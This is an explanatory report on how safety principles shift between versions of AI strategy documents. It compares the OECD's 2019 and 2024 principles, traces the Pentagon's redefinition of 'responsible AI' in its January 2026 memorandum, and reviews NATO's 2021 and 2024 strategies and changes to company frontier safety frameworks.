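# How safety principles disappear between successive versions of AI strategy documents

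## What counts as a principle disappearing

In an AI strategy document, a government, military alliance or company sets out its aims for artificial intelligence and the rules it intends to follow. Most contain principles, which are general rules about how people should build or use AI. A principle might require a bank to be able to explain why its software refused a loan, or a soldier to keep control of a weapon. Canada published what most observers count as the first national strategy in 2017. By the end of 2025 there were 95 national strategies, according to *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), and most major economies had updated theirs or were doing so. Companies publish comparable documents. After an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers issued safety frameworks, which tie particular safeguards to particular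 model capabilities. Developers revise these frameworks often, and Zhu (2026) collected nine versions from Anthropic alone for *Silent Revision*.

A principle can seem to disappear between two versions of a strategy document for several reasons. The institution may have cancelled it, left it out of the new document while the old one stays in force, or moved it to a clause the reader did not read.

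### How binding each kind of text is

How much a missing sentence matters depends on the document that contained it. *Executive Orders*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that a US executive order, a written directive from the president, has the force of law if it rests on a power the president holds. But a new president can revoke a predecessor's orders immediately. *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), relayed the point that how easily a policy can be reversed depends on whether it was issued as an order, an agency policy statement or an agency rule.

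The US Defense Department sets out standing policy in "issuances". An instruction from DoD (2014) lists these as directives, instructions, manuals, directive-type memorandums and administrative instructions. The list does not include strategies, which set direction and priorities. If a new strategy omits a rule found in a directive, the directive therefore remains in force.

International statements of principle are weaker in law. The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 member countries, are a Recommendation, which does not bind members as an OECD Decision does. The current edition, *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes Recommendations as political commitments that the countries which sign up are expected to do their best to follow.

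A company writes its own safety framework and can change it, but law has begun to govern how it discloses those changes. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of any material modification, to publish the new text with a justification. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep a changelog of how and why the framework changed and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. These rules leave the company free to make changes. Neither requires it to list every commitment it altered, which is Zhu's main complaint about them.

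### Five kinds of change

A principle can leave a text, or lose force within it, in five ways.

- Rescission is the formal cancellation of an earlier document or rule. The Defense Department, which has called itself the Department of War (DoW) since 2025, marks it on the title page: the instruction from DoW (2026) that governs issuances carries a line headed "Reissues and Cancels", followed by the name of the 2016 instruction it replaces.
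- Omission means that the new version does not mention the principle, while nobody has cancelled the earlier text that stated it.
- Weakening keeps the principle in words that require less. In February 2025 xAI, the maker of the Grok models, committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards to test them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found only a sentence in the August version under which the company "may also provide" unredacted publications to such experts or to government agencies.
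- Redefinition keeps the name and changes the meaning, as the Pentagon did with "responsible AI" in a memorandum of January 2026.
- Relocation moves the principle to another clause, document, contract or law.

To tell these apart, a reader first has to check whether the old text is still in force. Sometimes the issuing body settles this. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy "builds upon and supersedes" the 2018 one, according to the web page where the US Government Accountability Office tracks what the department has done since the 2022 audit *Artificial Intelligence*. Even when a document has been superseded, a rule in it may still appear in another document that is in force.

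So the search has to include anything else that cites or repeats the principle. Zhu first recorded a removal when a passage on security audits disappeared between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. A second check turned up a counterpart in the company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and Zhu changed the code to relocation. A principle can also weaken in the same revision that moves it, as this one did. The old passage described plans for audits, with an expectation of independent validation and testing by renowned outside experts, while the new one describes regular tests and independent review in general terms.

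Zhu also ranks verbs by strength of commitment, with "must", "will" and "commit to" at the top, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "could", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". A plain statement of practice in the present tense ("we test") ranks with the strongest. This ranking identifies the change in the xAI case but misses others. Microsoft wrote that it "will" discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and in the next version that it "will" do so at least every twelve months. The verb stayed the same, but the required frequency halved. Zhu therefore also compares scope, thresholds, who has to act, what the company must disclose and what follows from a bad result. Zhu treats a list after "including" as fixing what the rule covers, so dropping an item changes the rule, whereas a list after "for example" only illustrates it.

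The issuer's own summary of changes is a poor substitute for this work. Zhu found 392 material changes across eight company revisions that came with a published account, and judged that the accounts failed to identify 64 percent of them, or 30 percent if a vague mention is enough. The difference between these figures matters because the coders, all of them language models except Zhu, disagreed most about which mentions were vague. Some unreported changes were also made under an unchanged label. The companies replaced nine files at the same address or under the same version name, and two of the replacements had material differences.

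### The OECD principles of 2019 and 2024

The OECD's AI principles make a good test case because both versions are public in full and the organisation published its reasons. Ministers adopted them in May 2019. In November 2023 the OECD changed only the definition of an AI system, and on 3 May 2024 it revised the principles themselves. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the wording from just before the revision, and the *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the new wording.

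Traceability means keeping records of data, processes and decisions so that someone can later work out how a system arrived at a result. The 2019 text places it in part (b) of clause 1.4, on robustness, security and safety. Part (a) covers systems functioning properly without unreasonable safety risk, and part (c) covers risk management. Clause 1.5, on accountability, is a single sentence under which "AI actors" (those who develop, deploy or operate AI) should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles.

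In the 2024 text, the OECD moved traceability and risk management from clause 1.4 to clauses 1.5(b) and 1.5(c). A reader who compared only clause 1.4 in the two versions would wrongly conclude that the OECD had dropped both.

The traceability sentence moved almost word for word, with one noun changed. AI actors still "should ensure traceability" of the same things, with the same allowances for context and the state of the art, but the records should now allow analysis of a system's "outputs" instead of its "outcomes". An output is what the system produces, while an outcome can include what then happens to somebody, so the new word arguably covers less. Both versions open the sentence with "To this end", but that end has changed from a system that works safely, in 2019, to an organisation that can answer for the system.

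The OECD (2024) explained the move in a report to its governing Council shortly before the vote. It said that work on accountability had shown that traceability and risk management apply to all the principles and to every phase of a system's life, and so belonged under accountability. The introduction to the current edition also mentions the move, so this is an announced relocation.

Other lines changed more than traceability did.

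| Subject | 2019 text | 2024 text | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 1.4(c); risks include privacy, digital security, safety and bias | 1.5(c); risks include "harmful bias", human rights, labour rights and intellectual property | Relocation, with a longer list and a narrower sense of bias |
| Plain explanation of a decision | 1.3(iv); for people who want to challenge a result | 1.3(iii); for everyone affected, "where feasible and useful" | Relocation within the clause, with a wider audience and a weaker duty |
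| Human safeguards | 1.2(b); "capacity for human determination" | 1.2(b); "capacity for human agency and oversight" | Possible redefinition |

The OECD deliberately chose the word "harmful" so that the text would cover only bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or that reinforces stereotypes. The line on human safeguards is harder to judge. Overseeing a system may be a weaker role than determining a result, because a person who oversees may only watch, but "agency" suggests a stronger role.

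The 2024 wording weakens the line on explanations in some ways and strengthens it in others. Under the 2019 wording, people harmed by a decision could expect plain information on the factors and logic behind it as the basis for a challenge. Under the 2024 wording, they should get information that lets them challenge the decision, with no mention of plain language or logic. Everyone affected should now get the plain account, which also covers the sources of the data, but only where this is feasible and useful. Zhu counts a commitment that is both weakened and strengthened as weakened, and flags it. This makes the totals look somewhat worse. In Zhu's company data, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 70 percent when the flagged cases are excluded.

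The revision also added a good deal:

- Clause 1.1 now names environmental sustainability as an aim.
- Clause 1.2 covers misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, with respect for freedom of expression, and safeguards against misuse and against uses outside a system's intended purpose.
- Clause 1.3 includes information on a system's capabilities and limitations.
- Clause 1.4 provides for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, and for measures to protect the integrity of information where technically feasible.
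- Clause 1.5 adds responsible business conduct, including co-operation with suppliers and users.
- The recommendations to governments now include working together so that their rules on AI are compatible.

The override provision came out of discussions about humans losing control of AI systems, a main topic at the summit Britain held in November 2023. So the clause gained a safety requirement in the same revision in which it seems to have lost traceability.

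In June 2019, ministers of the G20 group of large economies annexed the OECD's wording to a statement, and that annex still has the older arrangement, with traceability under robustness. A reader who took it for the current OECD text would make the opposite mistake and miss the revision.

Outside summaries can mislead too. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), a comparison published on the day of the revision, correctly reported that traceability had moved. But it also said that the terminology had shifted from "output" to "outcome", and that the plain explanation now served to challenge results instead of to understand them. The two official texts show the reverse in both cases.

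### Why counting words misleads

A quick way to compare versions is to count how often a term appears. "Traceability" appears once in both the 2019 and 2024 versions of the OECD's principles. Comparing the counts gives the right answer about whether the principle survived, but misses that its clause and purpose changed. The heading of clause 1.3 is also "Transparency and explainability" in both versions, although the duty under it changed.

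Counts by category can change when the categories are revised, even if the rules being counted stay the same. Giardini and Fritz sorted 74 types of regulatory requirement found in national AI rules under the OECD principles they matched, then re-sorted them after the OECD revised the principles. The share under accountability rose to 32 percent and the share under robustness fell, most steeply in Canada. The shares changed because the OECD had moved two paragraphs, even though no country had changed a law.

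The presence of a theme also doesn't amount to a commitment. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies and found the theme of ethical AI use in 68 of them. They found much less agreement on human rights as a goal, public participation in decisions, and principles such as diversity and inclusion. A government could keep the word "ethical" in every edition of its strategy while adding and removing the provisions that gave it content.

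Counting edits fails for a different reason. Most edits are trivial or overlap with others. Anthropic published a marked-up comparison of versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its framework, in which Zhu found fifteen altered passages. Six were editorial, and the other nine produced five substantive changes.

### What the public cannot compare

All of this assumes that a reader has both texts, but often one is public only as a summary. If the older version is a summary, the newer one will seem to have added principles that the full older text may already have contained. Zhu warns of this with Naver, a South Korean internet company whose 2024 framework is public only as an English summary page. If the newer version is a summary, principles that the full text may still contain will seem to have disappeared. NATO has released only summaries of its AI strategy and of the 2024 revision, so a principle's absence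 from them is weak evidence that the alliance dropped it.

Companies can also withdraw earlier versions of a document. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so readers cannot check the changes it lists.

A principle missing from the Pentagon's public AI documents may still apply under classified or internal rules, and the principles that do appear may have exceptions that outsiders cannot see. GAO issued its full report on the Pentagon's AI strategies in February 2022, and the public version it released in March left out the information that the department considered sensitive. The department's inventory of its AI activities also excluded classified work at the time.

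## How the Pentagon changed the meaning of responsible AI

Between 2020 and 2023, under presidents of both parties, the US Defense Department came to use "responsible AI" to mean putting its ethical principles for AI into practice. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, signed a new AI strategy that changed the meaning. Under the new strategy, the department should use models without ideological "tuning" or limits set by the supplier. Hegseth left the ethical principles out of the strategy but did not cancel them.

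### Five principles and a programme to apply them

The department released its first AI strategy, dated 2018, in February 2019 with the notice *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019). One of the strategy's five lines of work was leadership in military ethics and AI safety. Under it, the department promised to set out principles for using AI lawfully and ethically, but the strategy did not yet include them. It also gave little detail on risk. GAO later reviewed the department's nine AI strategies and plans and found no full description of the risks of adopting AI.

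The principles followed in February 2020, in a memorandum from Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense. Lopez (2020), in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, announced their formal adoption. In substance they are:

- **Responsible.** Staff exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- **Equitable.** The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias in its AI.
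- **Traceable.** The people involved with a system have an appropriate understanding of the technology, of how it was developed and of how it operates. Its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- **Reliable.** Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system exists.
- **Governable.** Engineers design a system to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences. The department can disengage or switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

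The definitions leave much unspecified, such as what level of judgment is "appropriate". But a reviewer can still use them to check whether a system has a stated use and whether someone can switch it off.

Esper served in Donald Trump's first administration. In May 2021, four months after Joe Biden took office, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the five principles in a memorandum of her own and added six "tenets" for carrying them out. The tenets covered:

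- governance, meaning who oversees AI and answers for it;
- warfighter trust, meaning the training, testing and monitoring that give troops grounds to rely on a system;
- the product and acquisition lifecycle, with tools and risk management from design onwards;
- requirements validation, which builds the principles into the formal statement of what a system must do;
- a responsible AI "ecosystem" of allies, universities and companies;
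- the workforce.

From then on, "responsible" was the official name for both one principle, about the duties of people, and the whole programme, including the other four principles.

In 2022 the department turned the tenets into a work plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. GAO counts 64 lines of effort in it, each assigned to an organisation or office. One of the first that the department completed was for its components, such as the military services and agencies, to appoint or hire people to lead the work. The Pathway also presents responsibility as a way to move faster, because people hesitate to use systems they are unsure of and should adopt a system sooner if it is shown to be trustworthy.

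Other texts repeated the principles with varying accuracy. In January 2023, the department revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, adding paragraphs of ethical principles that new weapons programs must follow, Breaking Defense reported. A Department of the Air Force web page describes the Pathway as guided by principles "like trust, accountability, and reliability". Of these, only "reliability" is close to the name of one of the five principles.

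In November 2023 the department issued its second main strategy, on the adoption of data, analytics and AI. It replaced the 2018 strategy but did not affect the principles, because Esper had issued them in a separate memorandum. The new strategy described a "hierarchy of needs" for AI, with good data at the bottom and responsible AI at the top. GAO found that it also covered the four parts of GAO's AI accountability framework: data, governance, performance and monitoring.

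### The memorandum of January 2026

Hegseth signed the third strategy on 9 January 2026. It was one of three memoranda issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), and he gave a speech on the programme three days later. The official copy is on the department's media site under the date 12 January, and Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy* links to it. The public text is six pages long and has a classified annex.

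Most of the Department of War (2026) memorandum is about pace. Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force and set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which range from experiments with swarms to a service that gives three million staff access to commercial chatbots. Each project has a single leader, reports progress monthly and must give a first demonstration within six months. Hegseth wanted suppliers' newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any non-statutory requirement. His list of "blockers" to eliminate includes security authorisations, test and evaluation, and rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring.

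The passage on responsible AI is a single paragraph near the end. Its heading begins "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" and goes on "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and "social ideology" have no place in the department. It must therefore not use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with objectively truthful answers. It must also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He then gave three orders:

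- The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's work on AI, had 90 days to set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models, as a main criterion for buying them.
- The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.
- The CDAO was to ensure that "all existing AI policy guidance" aligned with the memorandum. This order had no deadline.

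Hegseth called this a clarification, but it keeps little of the earlier meaning. The 2020 principles are mostly about the department's own conduct: whether its staff use judgment, test systems, keep records and can turn a system off. The 2026 paragraph is about the product the department buys and the terms on which the supplier sells it. For example, if a unit uses a target-recognition system in terrain where nobody has tested it, that is a failure of responsible AI under the 2020 principles, because the system is outside its defined uses. The same use raises no issue under the 2026 paragraph if the model is objective and the use is lawful.

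The treatment of bias changed in a similar way. The 2020 "equitable" principle covers unintended bias, the sort a developer fails to notice in the training data, while Hegseth's paragraph covers deliberate ideological tuning. A department could follow both rules at once. But a model with no ideological tuning may still recognise some people or vehicles less accurately than others, and only the 2020 rule requires anyone to look for that problem.

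In another much-quoted line, earlier in the memorandum under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", a phrase he did not explain. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend, so he may have meant that he was prepared to field systems that do not fully do so. But in the rest of the memorandum, "aligned" and "aligns" refer only to plans and policies that agree with one another, so he may instead have meant that projects should not wait until every office has signed off. The surrounding sentences, on cycle times and adoption rates, fit this second reading at least as well. The text therefore does not support quoting the line as an official decision to accept misaligned AI.

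Hegseth's memorandum redefines "responsible AI" and omits the five principles, although nothing in its public text rescinds Esper's memorandum. The order to align existing guidance does not itself change any principle, but it gave the CDAO a reason to rewrite or cancel older texts later.

### The 2023 and 2026 strategies compared

| Subject | 2023 strategy | 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Responsible AI is at the top of the "hierarchy of needs" | No mention of the 2020 principles |
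| Responsibility | Components carry out the strategy in line with their maturity, their missions and the law | Each project has one accountable leader; "responsible AI" describes which models to use |
| Risk | Governance and monitoring; components revise their rules as needed | Slowness is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment"; a board can waive non-statutory requirements |
| Speed | The department should realise the benefits of AI both responsibly and rapidly | "Speed wins"; the office reports monthly on how fast projects deploy |

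Both texts treat AI as a source of military advantage that the department has been too slow to use, and Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that both call for rapid adoption of commercial models. The department already aimed to remove policy barriers in 2023, but it listed this in the same goal as stronger governance. The 2026 text kept the aim of removing barriers and dropped stronger governance.

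Hegseth kept other Biden-era policy by name. He ordered components to deliver the data catalogues required by the memorandum "Creating Data Advantage" and to obey the accompanying "Data Decrees". Hicks signed that memorandum in May 2021, the same month as the one containing the six tenets. Party loyalty cannot explain the omission of the principles either, since a Trump appointee adopted them. Hegseth credited Trump's first term with establishing the American lead in military AI, but did not mention that the principles date from the same term.

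### The case for the change and the case against it

The department argues that it is in a race and that its own procedures are holding it back. In the speech that launched the strategy, Hegseth contrasted "a peacetime science fair" at home with the "wartime arms race" he said rivals were running, as quoted in *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*. He added that the fastest innovator would win modern wars. In the press release reprinted in Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of War launches AI Acceleration Strategy to fast-track military adoption*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era." The release presents removing DEI considerations as a way to get "objective, mission first systems".

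This argument has some merit. Commercial models improve within months, so a review that takes a year may approve a system that is already out of date. A supplier's usage policy can also stop a lawful operation, even though the supplier isn't accountable to voters. These are reasons to speed up approvals and change contracts, but they aren't evidence that the 2020 principles caused the delay. The memorandum contains no figures on how long any ethical review has delayed a project.

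The two sides disagree mainly about what slows adoption. If the main obstacle is paperwork between a finished system and its users, waivers will help. In 2022 the department said users hesitate because they do not trust the systems. If so, less checking could slow adoption. GAO took the department's earlier view in October 2026, writing that the department needs to develop AI responsibly so that troops can adopt it "quickly and confidently".

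Critics have focused on the loss of oversight. *Defense One* observed that the strategy does not mention ethical AI use and argued that commanders may now read the remaining rules in different ways, a problem the missing principles were meant to address. The article goes too far in counting "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the blockers Hegseth wanted to eliminate. He listed test and evaluation as a blocker, which is significant, but not the principles.

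*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on procurement law, argues in more detail that the memorandum abandons the department's earlier framework of assurance throughout a system's life and turns governance from a baseline into a "negotiable exception". Officials can now waive more rules, while retirements, buyouts and job cuts have left fewer acquisition staff able to judge when a waiver is safe. This is a stronger objection than the complaint about missing words. The five principles and the Pathway are department policy, so the board could waive a requirement that rests on them alone without amending the text, and a comparison of published versions would show no change.

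However, the board cannot waive a statute. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved draft legislation that would write the department's human judgment standard and testing criteria into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Others doubted that anyone could apply the new criterion. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* agreed that military AI needs to be factually accurate, but asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to strike first. The memorandum does not define objectivity in such cases, and Hegseth left that to the CDAO.

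### Whether the older texts still stand

Nothing in the public record up to early December 2026 shows that the Pentagon cancelled or rewrote the 2020 principles or the 2022 Pathway. The best evidence that both remain in effect is GAO's report of 14 October, published nine months after the memorandum. It describes responsible AI, in the present tense, as the approach that implements the ethical principles, and uses the Pathway to explain who is in charge of what. It also recommends that the CDAO address the responsible AI programme's workforce needs, which suggests that the programme still exists.

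This evidence is limited. GAO dates its description of roles to January 2026, so it may not reflect later decisions. GAO also presents the January memorandum as the latest step in the development of responsible AI, and repeats Hegseth's claim to have "clarified" the term. It says only that the CDAO's policy branch "plans to develop new or adjust existing AI policy" in response to the order to align existing guidance, which suggests the work was unfinished in October. Whether the department follows the principles that remain is a separate question. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reported from the same audit that the department's projects do not always do so.

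On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a second order to revise the department's guidance. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the military and the intelligence agencies, and gave officials 90 days to write several new policies, including a revision of Directive 3000.09. The Secretary and the heads of the other agencies must then update "all relevant policies and guidance" to match, and review them every year. Like Hegseth, Trump did not mention the 2020 principles. He did expressly rescind National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden had signed in October 2024, along with its associated guidance. So the administration does expressly rescind texts when it wants to remove them, but it has not publicly rescinded the principles.

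Some of the principles' content reappears in Trump's memorandum, sometimes under new names. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test and evaluate them. It defines reliability as performing as required without failure under given conditions, which is close to the 2020 principle of the same name. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This overlaps with the 2020 principle "governable", although the definition does not mention switching a system off. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable, but the sentence that says so concerns obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, while the 2020 duty covered the development and use of AI in general.

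Less remains of the other two principles. A ban on embedding "ideological bias" replaces the steps against unintended bias, and none of the four required qualities corresponds to "traceable". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June memorandum as part of a turn towards caution after guidance that put speed first. That is fair with regard to testing, but the memorandum restores only part of what Hegseth left out. Under the heading of "assurance", it also requires that no company be able to disable or restrict a system the military depends on, whereas assurance in the Pathway concerned only whether a system works.

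The new meaning of responsible AI has begun to reach contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" that John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, issued on 20 October 2026. The guidance gives buyers three templates: a form for choosing what a vendor must disclose, wording for the call for bids, and wording for the contract. Officials may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase, but compliance with the underlying White House rules is mandatory. One half of Hegseth's definition therefore now has standard contract wording. Because the rules come from an executive order of July 2025, the guidance does not show that the CDAO produced the objectivity benchmarks Hegseth had ordered for April. One of the rules, that models must acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete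 or contradictory, also resembles an ordinary reliability requirement.

It has become harder for outsiders to follow the alignment work. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and job titles, and the CDAO has become the Super Intelligence Office. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website names only two officials and that spokespeople would not describe its current structure. The order does not change existing regulations, and the office's head, Cameron Stanley, said that its programmes would continue "uninterrupted". But because the terminology has changed, a search for "responsible AI" in the department's next strategy could find nothing even if the strategy includes all five principles.

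## Explainability and traceability

A system is explainable if a person can understand why it gave a particular output. It is traceable if someone can audit its data, its design and the decisions people made while building and using it. NATO treats the two as a single principle, but a system can be traceable without being explainable.

Suppose an army uses a neural network to find missile launchers in drone footage, and the network labels a mobile crane as a launcher. The army's records show which version of the network was running, which frame it analysed, its confidence score, which analyst accepted the label, where the training images came from and what error rate the testers measured. An investigator can use these records to trace how the label was produced and accepted, but they don't explain why the network made the mistake. The network computed its answer from millions of numerical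 weights set during training, and reading those weights does not show which features of the crane caused the error. The records might show that the training set contained hardly any cranes, which would be a likely cause, but the investigator would need experiments to confirm it.

A system can also be explainable without being traceable. For example, a simple alarm might flag any boat that passes a harbour at more than 30 knots. Anyone can explain its alerts, but if nobody recorded who chose 30 knots, or on what evidence, an auditor cannot check whether the threshold makes sense.

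### NATO's six principles of 2021

NATO's defence ministers agreed its first AI strategy on 21 October 2021, as NATO (2021) announced. In it, the member countries (the "Allies") and NATO itself committed to ensuring that the AI they develop or consider deploying follows six Principles of Responsible Use. The public summary from NATO defines each of them. In substance they are:

- Lawfulness: people develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law as applicable.
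- Responsibility and accountability: people apply appropriate judgment and care, and clear human responsibility ensures accountability.
- Explainability and traceability: applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through "review methodologies, sources, and procedures". This covers verification, assessment and validation by NATO, by national authorities or by both.
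- Reliability: each application has explicit, well-defined use cases, and testing covers its safety, security and robustness within them throughout its life.
- Governability: applications serve their intended functions and allow appropriate human-machine interaction. People can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data sets.

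According to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024), NATO's six principles strongly reflect the five that the US Defense Department adopted the year before NATO adopted its own. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) also describes the two sets as relatively similar. NATO's third principle closely resembles the American "traceable" principle, which, as *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) paraphrases it, requires transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation. NATO kept the methodologies, sources and procedures, and added the word "explainability" before them.

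As a result, the principle's name suggests more than its definition requires. "Appropriately understandable" could mean that an operator can see why the system raised a particular alert, or only that an engineer knows in general how such systems work. NATO did not specify who has to understand the system, or how well. The rest of the definition covers review and validation, which people can do without knowing the reason for any single output. An armed force with good records and thorough tests could plausibly claim to comply while operating a system that nobody can explain.

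### What NATO changed in July 2024

Allied leaders endorsed a revised strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. NATO (2024) said that the revision built on the 2021 strategy, and listed "advancing the implementation" of the principles among its priorities. NATO's public summary of the revision names all six principles in one sentence, about Allies' endorsement of them in 2021. It does not define them, and afterwards refers to them only as "PRUs".

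The words "explainability" and "traceability" each occur exactly once in both summaries, although only the first summary defines them.

| Subject | 2021 summary | 2024 summary |
|---|---|---|
| The six principles | Defined one by one | Named once, without definitions |
| Responsible use as an aim | NATO and Allies lead by example | The same aim, word for word |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | NATO should use it "as soon as possible", where applicable |
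| Disinformation | Adversaries may turn the public against military AI | AI-enabled campaigns may affect elections and demoralise armed forces |
| Adoption | Proposals for use cases, new structures and programmes | Delivery of use cases, and measurable steps through NATO's defence planning |
| Assessment before deployment | NATO "will conduct" risk or impact assessments | No such promise; more assessment templates and review processes |

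NATO kept the principle of explainability and traceability by referring back to the text that defines it, so none of the five kinds of change applies to the principle itself. The newer summary omits only the definition, which has little effect because the 2021 strategy still stands. NATO's web page *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November 2026, presents the two strategies together under the heading "Current strategies for transformation" and lists all six principles. The full 2024 text, which is not public, may repeat the definitions.

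The surrounding commitments became looser. In the 2021 text, Allies and NATO "commit to ensuring" that their AI follows the principles. In the 2024 summary, NATO "should accelerate" the adoption of AI in accordance with them. The main instruction is now to adopt AI faster, and the principles are a condition on how. The newer sentence doesn't replace the stronger commitment, which nobody cancelled, but it indicates what NATO most wanted from the revision. The 2024 summary also omits the promise to assess risks or impacts before deployment.

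Generative AI was the stated reason for revising the strategy, and NATO was mostly interested in using it. Two months before the summit, Nguyen (2024) said the coming revision would focus on "accelerating responsible adoption" in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a set of slides from the alliance's headquarters. The summary also calls for an alliance-wide testing network. In its announcement, NATO said the strategy identified AI-enabled disinformation as a concern for the first time. *Breaking Defense* compared the disinformation passage with a shorter one from 2021, but the earlier passage was about propaganda against military AI.

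In an addition that bears on traceability, NATO listed the technical and governance difficulty of using civilian products in a military setting as one of several problems that deserved its attention. An army can document the training data for an image classifier it trains itself, but it depends on the developer for that information when it buys a general-purpose model.

### The review board and its certification standard

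In October 2022 NATO defence ministers agreed to create a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. NATO announced that the board's first task was to develop a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI. Each member country nominates one person to the board from government, academia, business or civil society.

NATO's founding summary gives the board three jobs: writing toolkits, guiding NATO's own bodies and supporting the Allies. Leaders of AI projects inside NATO are to assess periodically how well their projects follow the principles. NATO's bodies must comply with the certification standard once it exists, while Allies can choose whether to use the board's products. Under the summary, the board should also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. NATO's concern with speed therefore predates both the 2024 revision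 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after ministers created the board.

The board first met on 7 February 2023. NATO (2023) reported that the board would finish the standard by the end of that year and turn the principles into concrete checks, "notably in terms of governability, traceability and reliability". Explainability is missing from that list, even though it shares a principle with traceability. The word "notably" means the list may be incomplete, but the omission makes sense for what NATO called a process standard, which covers how a team builds and manages a system. An assessor can check whether a team kept records and held reviews much more easily than whether an operator understood an output.

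Nearly three years after the deadline, NATO has not published a standard. The timeline on its November 2026 web page lists the start of the work but not its completion, and the public summary of the 2024 strategy mentions neither the board nor its standard. In an article for the NATO Association of Canada, McDermid observes that the alliance still has no overarching standard for monitoring how well it mitigates bias. NATO may have an internal version, but it announced the standard as a help to "industries and institutions across the Alliance", and companies would need access to the standard to follow it.

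The board still exists, and the November 2026 page describes it as the focal point of NATO's efforts to govern AI responsibly. According to Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*, Nikos Loutas, who heads NATO's data and AI policy, said the board is there to keep the principles from being merely theoretical, and that it gives guidance, sets limits and helps Allies share information. The self-assessments are the only check in the board's founding summary that did not have to wait for the standard, but they are a weak check because the people who run each project also judge it.

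NATO has made more visible progress on traceability through its data policy. In August 2025, NATO (2025) described a Data Quality Framework that aligns its data management with the AI principles. The framework includes guidance on "lineage tracking", which means recording where data came from and what people or programs did to it. These records help an auditor who suspects bad data, but they do not document a model's design or an officer's decision to rely on the model.

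Systems also need security accreditation before NATO can deploy them on its networks. *Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements* (2026), a report from the Lithuanian university MRU, explains that a designated authority certifies them against classified or restricted security policies. The Maven Smart System, an AI platform that links NATO's command and control systems, has full accreditation, according to Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*. It supports any AI model, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. Security accreditation concerns the protection of information and doesn't ensure that a commander can understand why one of these models made a recommendation.

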